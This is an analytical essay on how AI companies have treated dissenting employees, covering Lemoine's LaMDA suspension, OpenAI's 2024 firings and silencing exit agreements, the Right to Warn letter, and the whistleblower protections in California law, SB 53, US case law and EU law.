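### The alternatives

Dismissing Lemoine on 6 June, instead of placing him on paid leave, would have saved Google several weeks' pay but achieved little else, since he had the transcript and was already in touch with a reporter. The dismissal would also have come a day after he went to a senator's office and before any investigation, which would have made a claim of retaliation easier to argue. Paid leave gave Google time to build a record, which Lemoine described more critically as getting its "legal ducks" in a row.

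Google could instead have let Lemoine publish the conversation alongside its own reply. By mid-June the transcript was online and a spokesman was rebutting it anyway, but reporters also had a suspension to write about. Google's position was strong, because its own staff overwhelmingly disagreed with him and outside experts were likely to as well. If it had agreed to publication in April or May, it could have removed product details from the text and invited independent researchers to test LaMDA. Most of the outsiders who rejected his claim had no access to LaMDA, so they were reasoning from how such systems work.

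There are good objections to letting Lemoine publish confidential material about an unreleased product. Google would have found it harder to refuse the next employee who asked, who might have had a worse reason. Publication would not have addressed his complaint of religious discrimination. He also wanted more than a hearing, because he thought LaMDA had rights that Google was ignoring. A public rebuttal might not have satisfied him, but it would probably have made it harder to present him as silenced by Google.

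### A dissenter who is probably wrong

Even if Lemoine was mistaken, that does not make his treatment matter less than Gebru's, because employees have to decide whether to speak before anyone knows who is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company punishes only the dissenters who turn out to be wrong, and that the punishment costs an employee $200,000. An engineer who thinks her warning has a 30% chance of being correct faces an expected cost of $140,000 (0.7 × $200,000), so a rule meant to spare people who are right still leaves her with 70% of the deterrent. The company should want to hear from her. If the fault she suspects would cost it $10 million, and a timely warning would prevent it, her warning is worth $3 million on average.

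The company is also judging a complaint about itself. That conflict of interest hardly matters in Lemoine's case, because so many outsiders agreed with Google, but colleagues with a better-founded worry may notice only that he complained and lost his job.

Lemoine told Futurism that he had warned Google about LaMDA's effect on vulnerable users. Its developers had trained it to help people with their needs, and in his testing this led it to psychoanalyse them, which he considered dangerous. That concern could be valid even if he was wrong about LaMDA being sentient. His leak also showed how convincing an unreleased chatbot had become, five months before ChatGPT came out.

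However, a company has limited attention to give any one concern. Google says it spent many months on a claim it found baseless, and a company that has reviewed a concern properly is entitled at some point to close the matter. It can do that without punishing anyone, by telling the employee that the discussion is over and letting them keep disagreeing. A widely publicised false alarm may also make the public slower to believe the next employee who speaks out.

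An employee who raises an honest concern inside the company needs the same protection whether they are right or mistaken. Publishing confidential material is different, because the case for breaking a promise of secrecy depends on what the public gains, and the public gains less from a false claim. Even then, it is fair to judge employees by what they had good reason to believe at the time and how hard they tried to check it. By his own account, Lemoine did try to check his claim, but he published after a review had gone against him and hundreds of colleagues had used the same system without agreeing with him. Google had adequate grounds to discipline him for publishing the transcript. Its grounds for suspending him five days earlier are less clear, because they included his contacts with Congress.

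## OpenAI in 2024: dismissals for leaking and agreements that kept leavers silent

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Unlike Google in Lemoine's case, OpenAI apparently did not suspend them first. A month later the press revealed that OpenAI had for years required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused.

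### The alleged leaks

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the dismissals. They followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team.

The timing invited speculation that the dismissals were linked to the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. The board soon reinstated him, after nearly all the staff signed a letter in his support. Aschenbrenner was one of the few who did not sign. The Information described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in Altman's removal. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, shortly before the dismissals.

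Aschenbrenner gave his account on 4 June in Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, in which Patel introduced him as a friend. He said the trouble began in 2023 with a memo in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key technical secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

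Some months later a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AI and security, his and his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman. The company searched his files and found that he had sent three outside researchers a document for comment. It discussed the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner said such sharing was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not think the date was sensitive, because the company had already announced a four-year plan for superalignment.

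OpenAI also accused him of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked, and of being unforthcoming during the investigation because he had not at first remembered who had received the document. But he said the company told him that "this is a firing and not a warning" because of the earlier warning over the memo.

If that is accurate, he would not have been fired for the leak alone. Sending the memo to the board was internal whistleblowing. An employer that counts a warning for such a report towards a dismissal is punishing the employee for reporting, even if the employee later did breach confidentiality.

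Part of OpenAI's position is easy to defend. A confidentiality rule would mean little if each author could decide what to remove before sending a document outside the company, and an investigator has reason to worry about an employee who cannot say where a document went. Patel suggested that the company might also object to an employee who went over his managers' heads. Aschenbrenner admitted that he had not always been diplomatic, and said OpenAI could reasonably have parted with him openly over their disagreements.

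His account is the only detailed one, and OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. As in Mitchell's case, whether the stated reason was a pretext depends partly on how the company treated others who did the same thing.

Far less is known about Izmailov. The Information could not establish what either man had leaked, and it is unclear whether the two cases were connected. Izmailov does not seem to have given his side publicly since. His silence is hard to interpret because it is not publicly known whether he signed an exit agreement, and if he did, its secrecy term would have stopped him from saying so.

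### What Aschenbrenner published

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his "cliff", the date when an employee's first shares vest. It still offered him shares worth close to $1 million if he signed an exit agreement. He refused and told Patel that "freedom is priceless".

He used that freedom on the day of the interview by publishing a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI could arrive by 2027, that AI companies were poorly protected against Chinese espionage, and that the American government would eventually take charge of the technology. He said OpenAI had held the 2027 date and the prediction about the government against him after he mentioned them to a few outside researchers.

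According to Fortune (2025), the essays went viral and Aschenbrenner turned them into the investment thesis of a $1.5 billion hedge fund. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund nearly collapsed in July 2026 and had to sell much of its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. It was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026).

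He might have written the essays anyway, but OpenAI was very unlikely to let an employee publish them. Most readers presumably came for the forecasts, but the essays also brought his complaint about OpenAI's security, previously heard only by colleagues and a few directors, to a much larger audience. He went public after about two months, which fits the prediction that dismissed employees speak soon, although the $1 million should have kept him silent if money were all that mattered.

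### How the exit agreements worked

On 17 May 2024 Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed the agreements that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Her article in Vox, along with company documents that former employees leaked soon afterwards, shows how the arrangement worked:

1. New employees received part of their pay as units, a form of share in the company. The paperwork stated that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, so few people gave the line much thought.
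2. On leaving, employees discovered that the release came with a non-disparagement clause. It barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives.
3. A secrecy term covered the agreement itself. A former employee who admitted that it existed was already in breach.
4. The deadline was short. In at least two cases OpenAI gave the leaver seven days to sign, and it resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer.
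5. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested units.

When one former employee hired a lawyer and still refused, OpenAI instead threatened to exclude him from future share sales. This could be almost as costly as cancellation, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange and staff could normally sell them only when the company arranged a buyer. In December 2024, for example, Goldman (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees were due to receive millions of dollars each by selling shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank.

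OpenAI secured silence with pay its employees had already earned, whereas other employers offer severance. In the formula for the expected cost of speaking out, the payment that depends on silence (S) became the employee's entire vested stake. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, according to an estimate cited in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. At a hypothetical price of $1 million each, buying the same promise from 500 people with new money would have cost OpenAI $500 million.

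AIWI traces the practice to about 2017, but Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and the release of former staff

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024 and wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AGI approached. He first mentioned an exit agreement on 11 May, when he confirmed in a comment that he had refused to sign one. He expected to lose units that made up about 85% of his family's net worth because of this refusal. The press estimated their value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

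Kokotajlo said he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet" and was a bit scared of media attention. He was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he took on when he joined, and did not object to it. A lifelong non-disparagement clause also covers what the company does after the employee leaves, which nobody can assess in seven days.

The comment spread widely, and Piper's article appeared six days later, in the same week that Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of the superalignment team, resigned. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". Outsiders were asking why nobody who had left OpenAI would talk, and they found an answer in the article.

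OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication, according to AIWI. The next day Altman posted an apology. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known the exit papers threatened to do so. Vox then published company documents that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may not have known because he signed them without reading them closely, but that would not excuse him. Kwon told staff that colleagues had noticed the provision about a month before the article, around the time Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo left.

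Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman, Kwon and another executive answered employees' questions about the agreements at a company meeting on 22 May. The next day OpenAI told former staff in a memo, quoted by NBC Los Angeles (2024), that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses and to drop them from its standard exit papers. Since the promise about units covered people who had refused to sign, Kokotajlo apparently kept his.

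The release did not cover mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the former employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Mutual clauses are presumably most common among senior people, who are better able to negotiate and often know the most. AIWI counted five former employees who had publicly confirmed their release, but the others had no particular reason to announce theirs.

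### Why the silence held, and then broke

The agreements worked for so long partly because each departing employee had to decide alone whether to sign. The secrecy term made it hard to find out whether others had refused, or whether OpenAI had carried out its threat. OpenAI has said it never did, but the employees did not know that when they were deciding.

The secrecy of the agreements also misled outsiders. If former employees don't criticize a company, a job applicant or a regulator may conclude that there is little to criticize. Outsiders could discount the silence if they knew that the employees had signed non-disparagement clauses.

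But the secret would last only as long as everyone kept it. Suppose each leaver independently has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of refusing to sign and saying so. The chance that the secret lasts through n departures is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 departures and less than 1% after 500. So even a company that silences almost every leaver should expect the secret to get out eventually. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both refused to sign, so the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not quite right that until Kokotajlo "everyone signed". Of the two, only Kokotajlo made his refusal public before the scandal.

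Once the agreements became public, the terms that had kept leavers silent embarrassed OpenAI. Piper could report the story by describing a contract, whereas proving that OpenAI was unsafe would have required inside information and expert judgement. The terms also affected every employee who owned units, including those with no interest in AI safety, because they could now see that the company claimed the power to cancel this part of their pay. According to Bloomberg, some employees "bristled" at the link between shares and non-disparagement. Publicity also made it safer for the next leaver to refuse to sign, since OpenAI would have found it hard to cancel anyone's units while reporters were following the story.

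The criticism that the agreements delayed is harder to identify. William Saunders, who had worked on the superalignment team, left in February 2024, signed an open letter on 4 June and testified to the US Senate in September. If he had signed the usual papers, the release on 23 May would explain the timing. In August Kokotajlo said, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. Investors and regulators would want to know this, and under the agreement he could have lost his units for saying it. But nobody has identified a specific danger to users that a former employee kept quiet about because of the clause.

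### The ordinary case for exit agreements

Much of what OpenAI asked of departing staff was normal. AI companies spend heavily on research that a rival could copy from a few pages of notes, so they have good reason to require confidentiality. Aschenbrenner himself complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely. Staff can also discuss problems more freely inside the company if they trust each other not to make those discussions public.

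A general release protects the employer from a lawsuit years later and lets both sides treat the matter as closed. Even a non-disparagement clause can be fair, because a dismissed employee may prefer to avoid a public quarrel that could put off future employers and instead take six months' pay and the company's promise not to criticise them.

To protect trade secrets, a company needs a duty of confidentiality, which OpenAI's employees had accepted when they joined. It does not need to ban former employees from voicing opinions or from revealing that their exit agreement exists. Aschenbrenner said that tying vested equity to a promise of silence was "pretty rough", but that a severance agreement might be different. Severance at least gives employees something new in return for the promise, and those who decline it are no worse off.

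In July 2024, a public discussion on LessWrong revealed that Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and that at least some of the agreements barred signers from disclosing those terms. There is no sign that Anthropic ever threatened departing employees' vested shares. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce those already signed, and that anyone who had signed was free to say so.

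Anthropic's agreements were fairer to employees, who could refuse to sign and still keep what they had earned. The difference matters less to the public, because in both cases people who knew the company well had promised not to criticise it and outsiders could not tell. Anthropic began removing the non-criticism terms little more than a week after OpenAI backed down, and announced this only when outsiders were already asking.

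Other AI developers have made uneven progress. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies on whether their agreements leave staff free to report safety concerns. In the January 2026 edition, as summarised by AIWI, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, while OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection.

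### The "Right to Warn" letter

The exposure of the agreements also brought dissenters together. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after reading the Vox article and gave free legal representation to the group that formed around Kokotajlo. On 4 June the group published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

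The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks of AI are not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
- It will set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
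- It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand two weeks earlier. The fourth is the most contentious, because the employee would presumably decide when the other processes had failed. Lemoine could have claimed its protection, since he had taken his concern to senior executives before he published the transcript. To limit the risk, the signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. But they held that employees should remain free to go to the public until then, and no company had a process that met their description.

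The letter described no specific incident. Kokotajlo was blunter in an interview with The New York Times, quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, saying that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI. Neither the letter nor the interview gave evidence of a particular danger. Since the signatories still owed their employers confidentiality, it is hard to tell whether they had no such evidence or were not free to share it.

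All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, twelve days after the company had promised to stop enforcing its clauses against leavers. The only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He still works there and leads a research team, so open dissent did not end his career, although the letter mostly criticised OpenAI. The anonymity suggests a chilling effect at OpenAI, but four people are too few to show how widespread it was.

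OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a new safety committee. Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who helped organise the letter, answered that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its commitments. OpenAI has since published its policy for internal reports, which it expanded in January 2026.

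### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

On 1 July 2024 one or more OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays rewards for information about violations. Their letter, which referred to a formal complaint, alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs* noted that they asked the commission to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. American law restricts agreements of this kind even where it allows an employer to pay employees not to talk to the press.

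A consent requirement would defeat the purpose of reporting to a regulator, because the employee would have to warn the company first. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator known for his work on whistleblower law, said the agreements appeared to "cast a chilling effect", quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had agreed. The answers could show whether the company had used the requirement, but not how many employees had decided against reporting without ever asking permission.

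Grassley also cited a Washington Post article of 12 July, in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" the safety tests for GPT-4o, a new model, to meet a launch date in May. By then, people had been using the model for two months. The exit agreements may have contributed to the delay, but some of those who eventually spoke out still worked at OpenAI and were not yet bound by one.

Five other senators had written to Altman in July to ask that OpenAI remove any terms that penalised employees for raising concerns. AIWI reports no publicly known action by the SEC on the complaint. The commission normally investigates in private, so it could have examined the agreements and closed the matter without telling the public. OpenAI had changed its exit papers before the complaint became known. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits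 media coverage for that change, since the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

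## What the law protects, and whether it treats suspension like dismissal

Most AI staff in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, work "at will". Unless a contract provides otherwise, the employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, and can suspend them just as freely. It does not have to be fair or right about the facts. To challenge a dismissal or suspension, an employee has to find a specific law that forbids the employer's reason.

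### California's general whistleblower law

For most of them that law is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers every industry. Its present wording dates from the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023). An employer may not retaliate against an employee who reports information to a government agency, the police, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects employees who give evidence to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. It does not list journalists, outside researchers or colleagues without that power.

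The employee can be mistaken, but must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. The protection applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety researchers because their job is to document a model's faults.

The section also applies when an employer acts because it "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". If a company suspends an engineer to keep her from telling a regulator about a violation, it has retaliated, even if she had not yet decided to report it.

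The main gap in California's section 1102.5 is that the report must concern a breach of law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York also protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and that California's section leaves out contractors, who do much of the industry's red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). When Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's directors his memo about poor security in 2023, he was probably telling people with authority over him. But poor security is not illegal in itself, so unless he had reason to think it broke a particular rule, section 1102.5 did not stop the company from giving him a warning.

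Trade secrets are a second difficulty. The section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information, and almost any useful report about an unreleased model contains some. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity does not protect their jobs.

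### Proving the reason

In the cases at Google and OpenAI, the two sides repeatedly argued over whether the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022) that whistleblowers suing under state law do not have to prove pretext.

Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in hardware stores. By his account, his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours no customer had ordered, so that the store would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually ended the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him, and some months later it dismissed him for missing his sales targets. He had missed them, and his evaluations had been falling before he complained.

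A federal trial court rejected his claim because he could not show that poor performance was a pretext. It had used a test from discrimination law, in which the employee must finally prove the employer's stated reason false. The California court held that the legislature had replaced this test in 2003, after the Enron scandal, with one in two steps:

1. The employee shows that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in the punishment. Other, legitimate factors may have contributed too.
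2. The employer must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if the employee had reported nothing.

Invented percentages can show how these standards differ, though courts don't assign any. Suppose jurors see a 60% chance that an engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for leaking a document. She passes the first step. The company's 65% would meet the ordinary civil standard, which requires only more than half. But the company loses because "clear and convincing" evidence requires a high probability, and 65% is too low.

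The rule suits disputes at AI companies, where the dissenter has often broken some policy as well. If Aschenbrenner's memo had been a protected disclosure, he would not have needed to disprove OpenAI's complaint about the shared document. The earlier warning, which he said the company cited when it fired him, would have been good evidence for the first step. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have fired him over the document alone.

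### What SB 53 added

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework and complying with it.

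The whistleblower provisions protect "covered employees", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from the theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The definition covers a safety engineer who tests for these risks, but probably not a colleague who trains models or handles user complaints, even if she notices the danger first. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts covered any employee or contractor before late amendments narrowed them.

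A covered employee can report a violation of the act's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report such a danger even if the company has broken no law. But the act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

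The definition would not cover a chatbot that made lonely users suicidal one at a time, even if it harmed thousands. It would also exclude the danger to vulnerable users that Lemoine said he had found in LaMDA.

Large developers must run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. To use the process, an employee only has to believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, which is a lower bar than the "reasonable cause" needed for protection against retaliation. In practice, managers may be able to guess who made a report if, for example, only four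 people ran the test it describes.

SB 53 uses the two-step test from *Lawson*. Its most distinctive remedy is a temporary order, which an employee can seek for quick relief. The court must grant suitable relief if there is "reasonable cause" to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force while the company appeals, but it cannot stop the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated.

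Whether employees can recover damages is less certain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees may recover damages for any harm. The whistleblower chapter mentions only lawyers' fees and court orders, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts litigation over what other remedies are available. The act makes its remedies cumulative, so employees can add claims under other laws. The attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty for breaches such as hiding an incident, making false statements about risk or ignoring the published framework, but retaliation is not among the listed breaches.

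The act's largest effect on staff may come from a different provision, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Breaking a promise in a framework now violates state law, and section 1102.5 protects anyone on the California staff who reports it. Kodama and Chen (2026) point this out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff published by METR. A product manager who learns that the company skipped a promised test is protected if she reports it, even though she is not a covered employee under the act.

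Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, warned that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees by also protecting reports of danger. The problem remains for everyone else, and they have little to report if the company's framework is vague.

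### One warning, five routes

Suppose a safety engineer in San Francisco tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. Ten days before launch, she finds that her company's next model can, and that the safeguard meant to stop it fails one time in five. In one version, managers cancelled a second round of tests that the company's published framework had promised. In the other, the framework promised no such tests and the launch is lawful.

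| Whom she tells | The company broke its framework | The launch is lawful but the danger is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected by section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 |
| The state attorney general | Protected by both | Protected by SB 53 |
| A member of Congress | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

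On paper, the law protects the first two routes in both versions because she is a covered employee. If a colleague on the marketing team made the same report, the law would protect none of the routes in the right-hand column.

It is unclear whether California law protects an employee who takes concerns to a member of Congress. SB 53 permits disclosure to "a federal authority" without defining the term. Section 1102.5 refers to a government agency, which in ordinary speech does not mean a single legislator, and to a public body conducting an inquiry, which can be a congressional committee. An employee would therefore have a stronger claim to protection if she answered a committee's questions than if she called her representative. New York's law avoids the doubt by naming Congress and its individual members. The question had practical importance for Lemoine, who gave documents to a senator's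 office the day before Google suspended him.

An employee who reports a concern to an evaluator such as METR has no statutory protection, even if the company hired the evaluator and told her to cooperate. That instruction may give her a good defence if the company accuses her of breaking its policy, but because she is employed at will, she may never get to present it to a judge. Telling a journalist is also unprotected by statute, and is much harder to defend under a confidentiality agreement.

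OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, as saying that disclosure to outside AI safety organisations "is not protected by any law that I'm aware of". Although Bullock has argued for stronger whistleblower laws, he said that in his opinion "it probably shouldn't be" protected. He added that this did not make the dismissals right.

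He gave no reasons there, but SB 53 suggests some. Employees' reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and officials must weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them on. A private group has to take such care only if it has signed an agreement to do so, and anyone can set up an organisation and call it an evaluator. A law that protected disclosure to every self-described evaluator would leave a company with little control over its secrets.

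However, an evaluator may understand the engineer's finding in an hour, while an attorney general's office may have nobody who can understand it. Bullock and Arnold themselves worried that without a clear process for handling reports, officials could underuse or ignore critical information, and ten days is not long to find out whether they will. Legislators could meet most of the objection with a narrower rule that protects staff who report to an evaluator the company has already engaged, if the evaluator is already bound by confidentiality and the matter falls within its task.

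### Suspension under American law

The ban on retaliation is the same whether the engineer's company dismisses her or puts her on paid leave. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers conduct protected by section 1102.5 among other things, lists employees who are "discharged, threatened with discharge, demoted, suspended" and entitles all of them to reinstatement and to lost wages and benefits. Since January 2024 it has also created a presumption of retaliation, which the employer can rebut, if the employer acts within 90 days of the protected activity. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a new chapter that the 2023 text of section 98.6 does not mention, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not get the presumption.

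None of these provisions distinguishes paid suspension from unpaid. Federal courts have long considered the difference, mostly in cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination at work and retaliation against people who complain of it. These cases are directly relevant to Gebru, Mitchell and Lemoine, who had all complained of discrimination.

The leading case is *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). Sheila White, a forklift operator at a railway yard in Tennessee, complained of sex discrimination. The railway moved her to harder manual work and later suspended her without pay for insubordination. After 37 days it decided that she had not been insubordinate, reinstated her and paid her for the lost weeks. The railway argued that she had suffered no real harm. The Supreme Court disagreed, because she and her family had lived for more than a month without her income,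 not knowing whether or when she could return. The Court held that retaliation is unlawful if it is "materially adverse", meaning that it might well dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining.

Paid leave avoids financial hardship, and many courts have concluded that an employee placed on it has no legal claim. In *Joseph v. Leavitt* (2006), the federal appeals court in New York held that paid leave during an investigation is not by itself an adverse action. That was a discrimination case, where the test was harder for an employee to meet than the one for retaliation. The federal appeals court that covers California took a different view in *Dahlia v. Rodriguez* (2013), about a police detective who was put on leave four days after he reported colleagues for abusing suspects. He said that because of the leave he lost on-call pay, investigative experience and the chance to sit the sergeant's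 exam. The court held that leave can be an adverse action in such circumstances. The case concerned a public employee's free speech, so it does not bind a judge in a dispute with a private company, but the same reasoning applies to an AI researcher who loses access to models for three months in a fast-changing field.

In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court made discrimination claims easier to prove. A police sergeant whose department had transferred her without cutting her pay needed to show only "some harm" to the terms of her employment, not significant harm. Older rulings that paid leave was too trivial to count are now open to question where they relied on the stricter test. But the court expressly kept the "materially adverse" standard from *Burlington Northern* for retaliation claims, so a dissenter must still meet it if she says the company suspended her for complaining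 rather than because of her sex.

By that standard, paid suspension at an AI company should often qualify. The threat of losing $2 million in unvested shares would dissuade most reasonable people from making a report, and a suspension makes that threat visible. The employer's best argument is that the leave was short, neutral and necessary for the investigation. Acas advises British employers to meet roughly these conditions.

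The larger difference is in what the employee can win. A dismissed engineer with $2 million in unvested shares can claim their value as part of her loss. If the company suspends her instead, keeps paying her and lets the shares continue to vest, her financial loss may be close to zero. She could still seek damages for any distress she can prove and a penalty of up to $10,000, which goes to the employee under section 1102.5. Few lawyers would take that case for a share of the proceeds. The law forbids both measures in nearly the same words, but an employer that wants to remove an inconvenient employee before a launch pays far less for suspending her illegally than for dismissing her. A temporary order under SB 53 is the only remedy suited to such a suspension, because a judge could send the engineer back to work before the launch.

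### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is more explicit. It requires member states to prohibit retaliation, and the first item in its list of examples is "suspension, lay-off, dismissal or equivalent measures". Once employees show that they made a report and suffered a detriment, the law presumes that the report caused the detriment, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds.

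The directive protects only reports about breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act was due to become one of them on 2 August 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). Before that date, a report about an AI system was covered only if it touched on another listed subject, such as product safety, consumer protection or personal data. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, so for about eight months staff could use it to report a breach of the AI Act without being sure that the directive protected them.

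Limiting protection to breaches of the law matters less in Europe than in California. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a grave danger may well be breaking the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about such risks. The examples of retaliation that Kodama and Chen quote from the chapter include dismissal, demotion and negative evaluations but not suspension, though the commitment covers retaliation "in any form".

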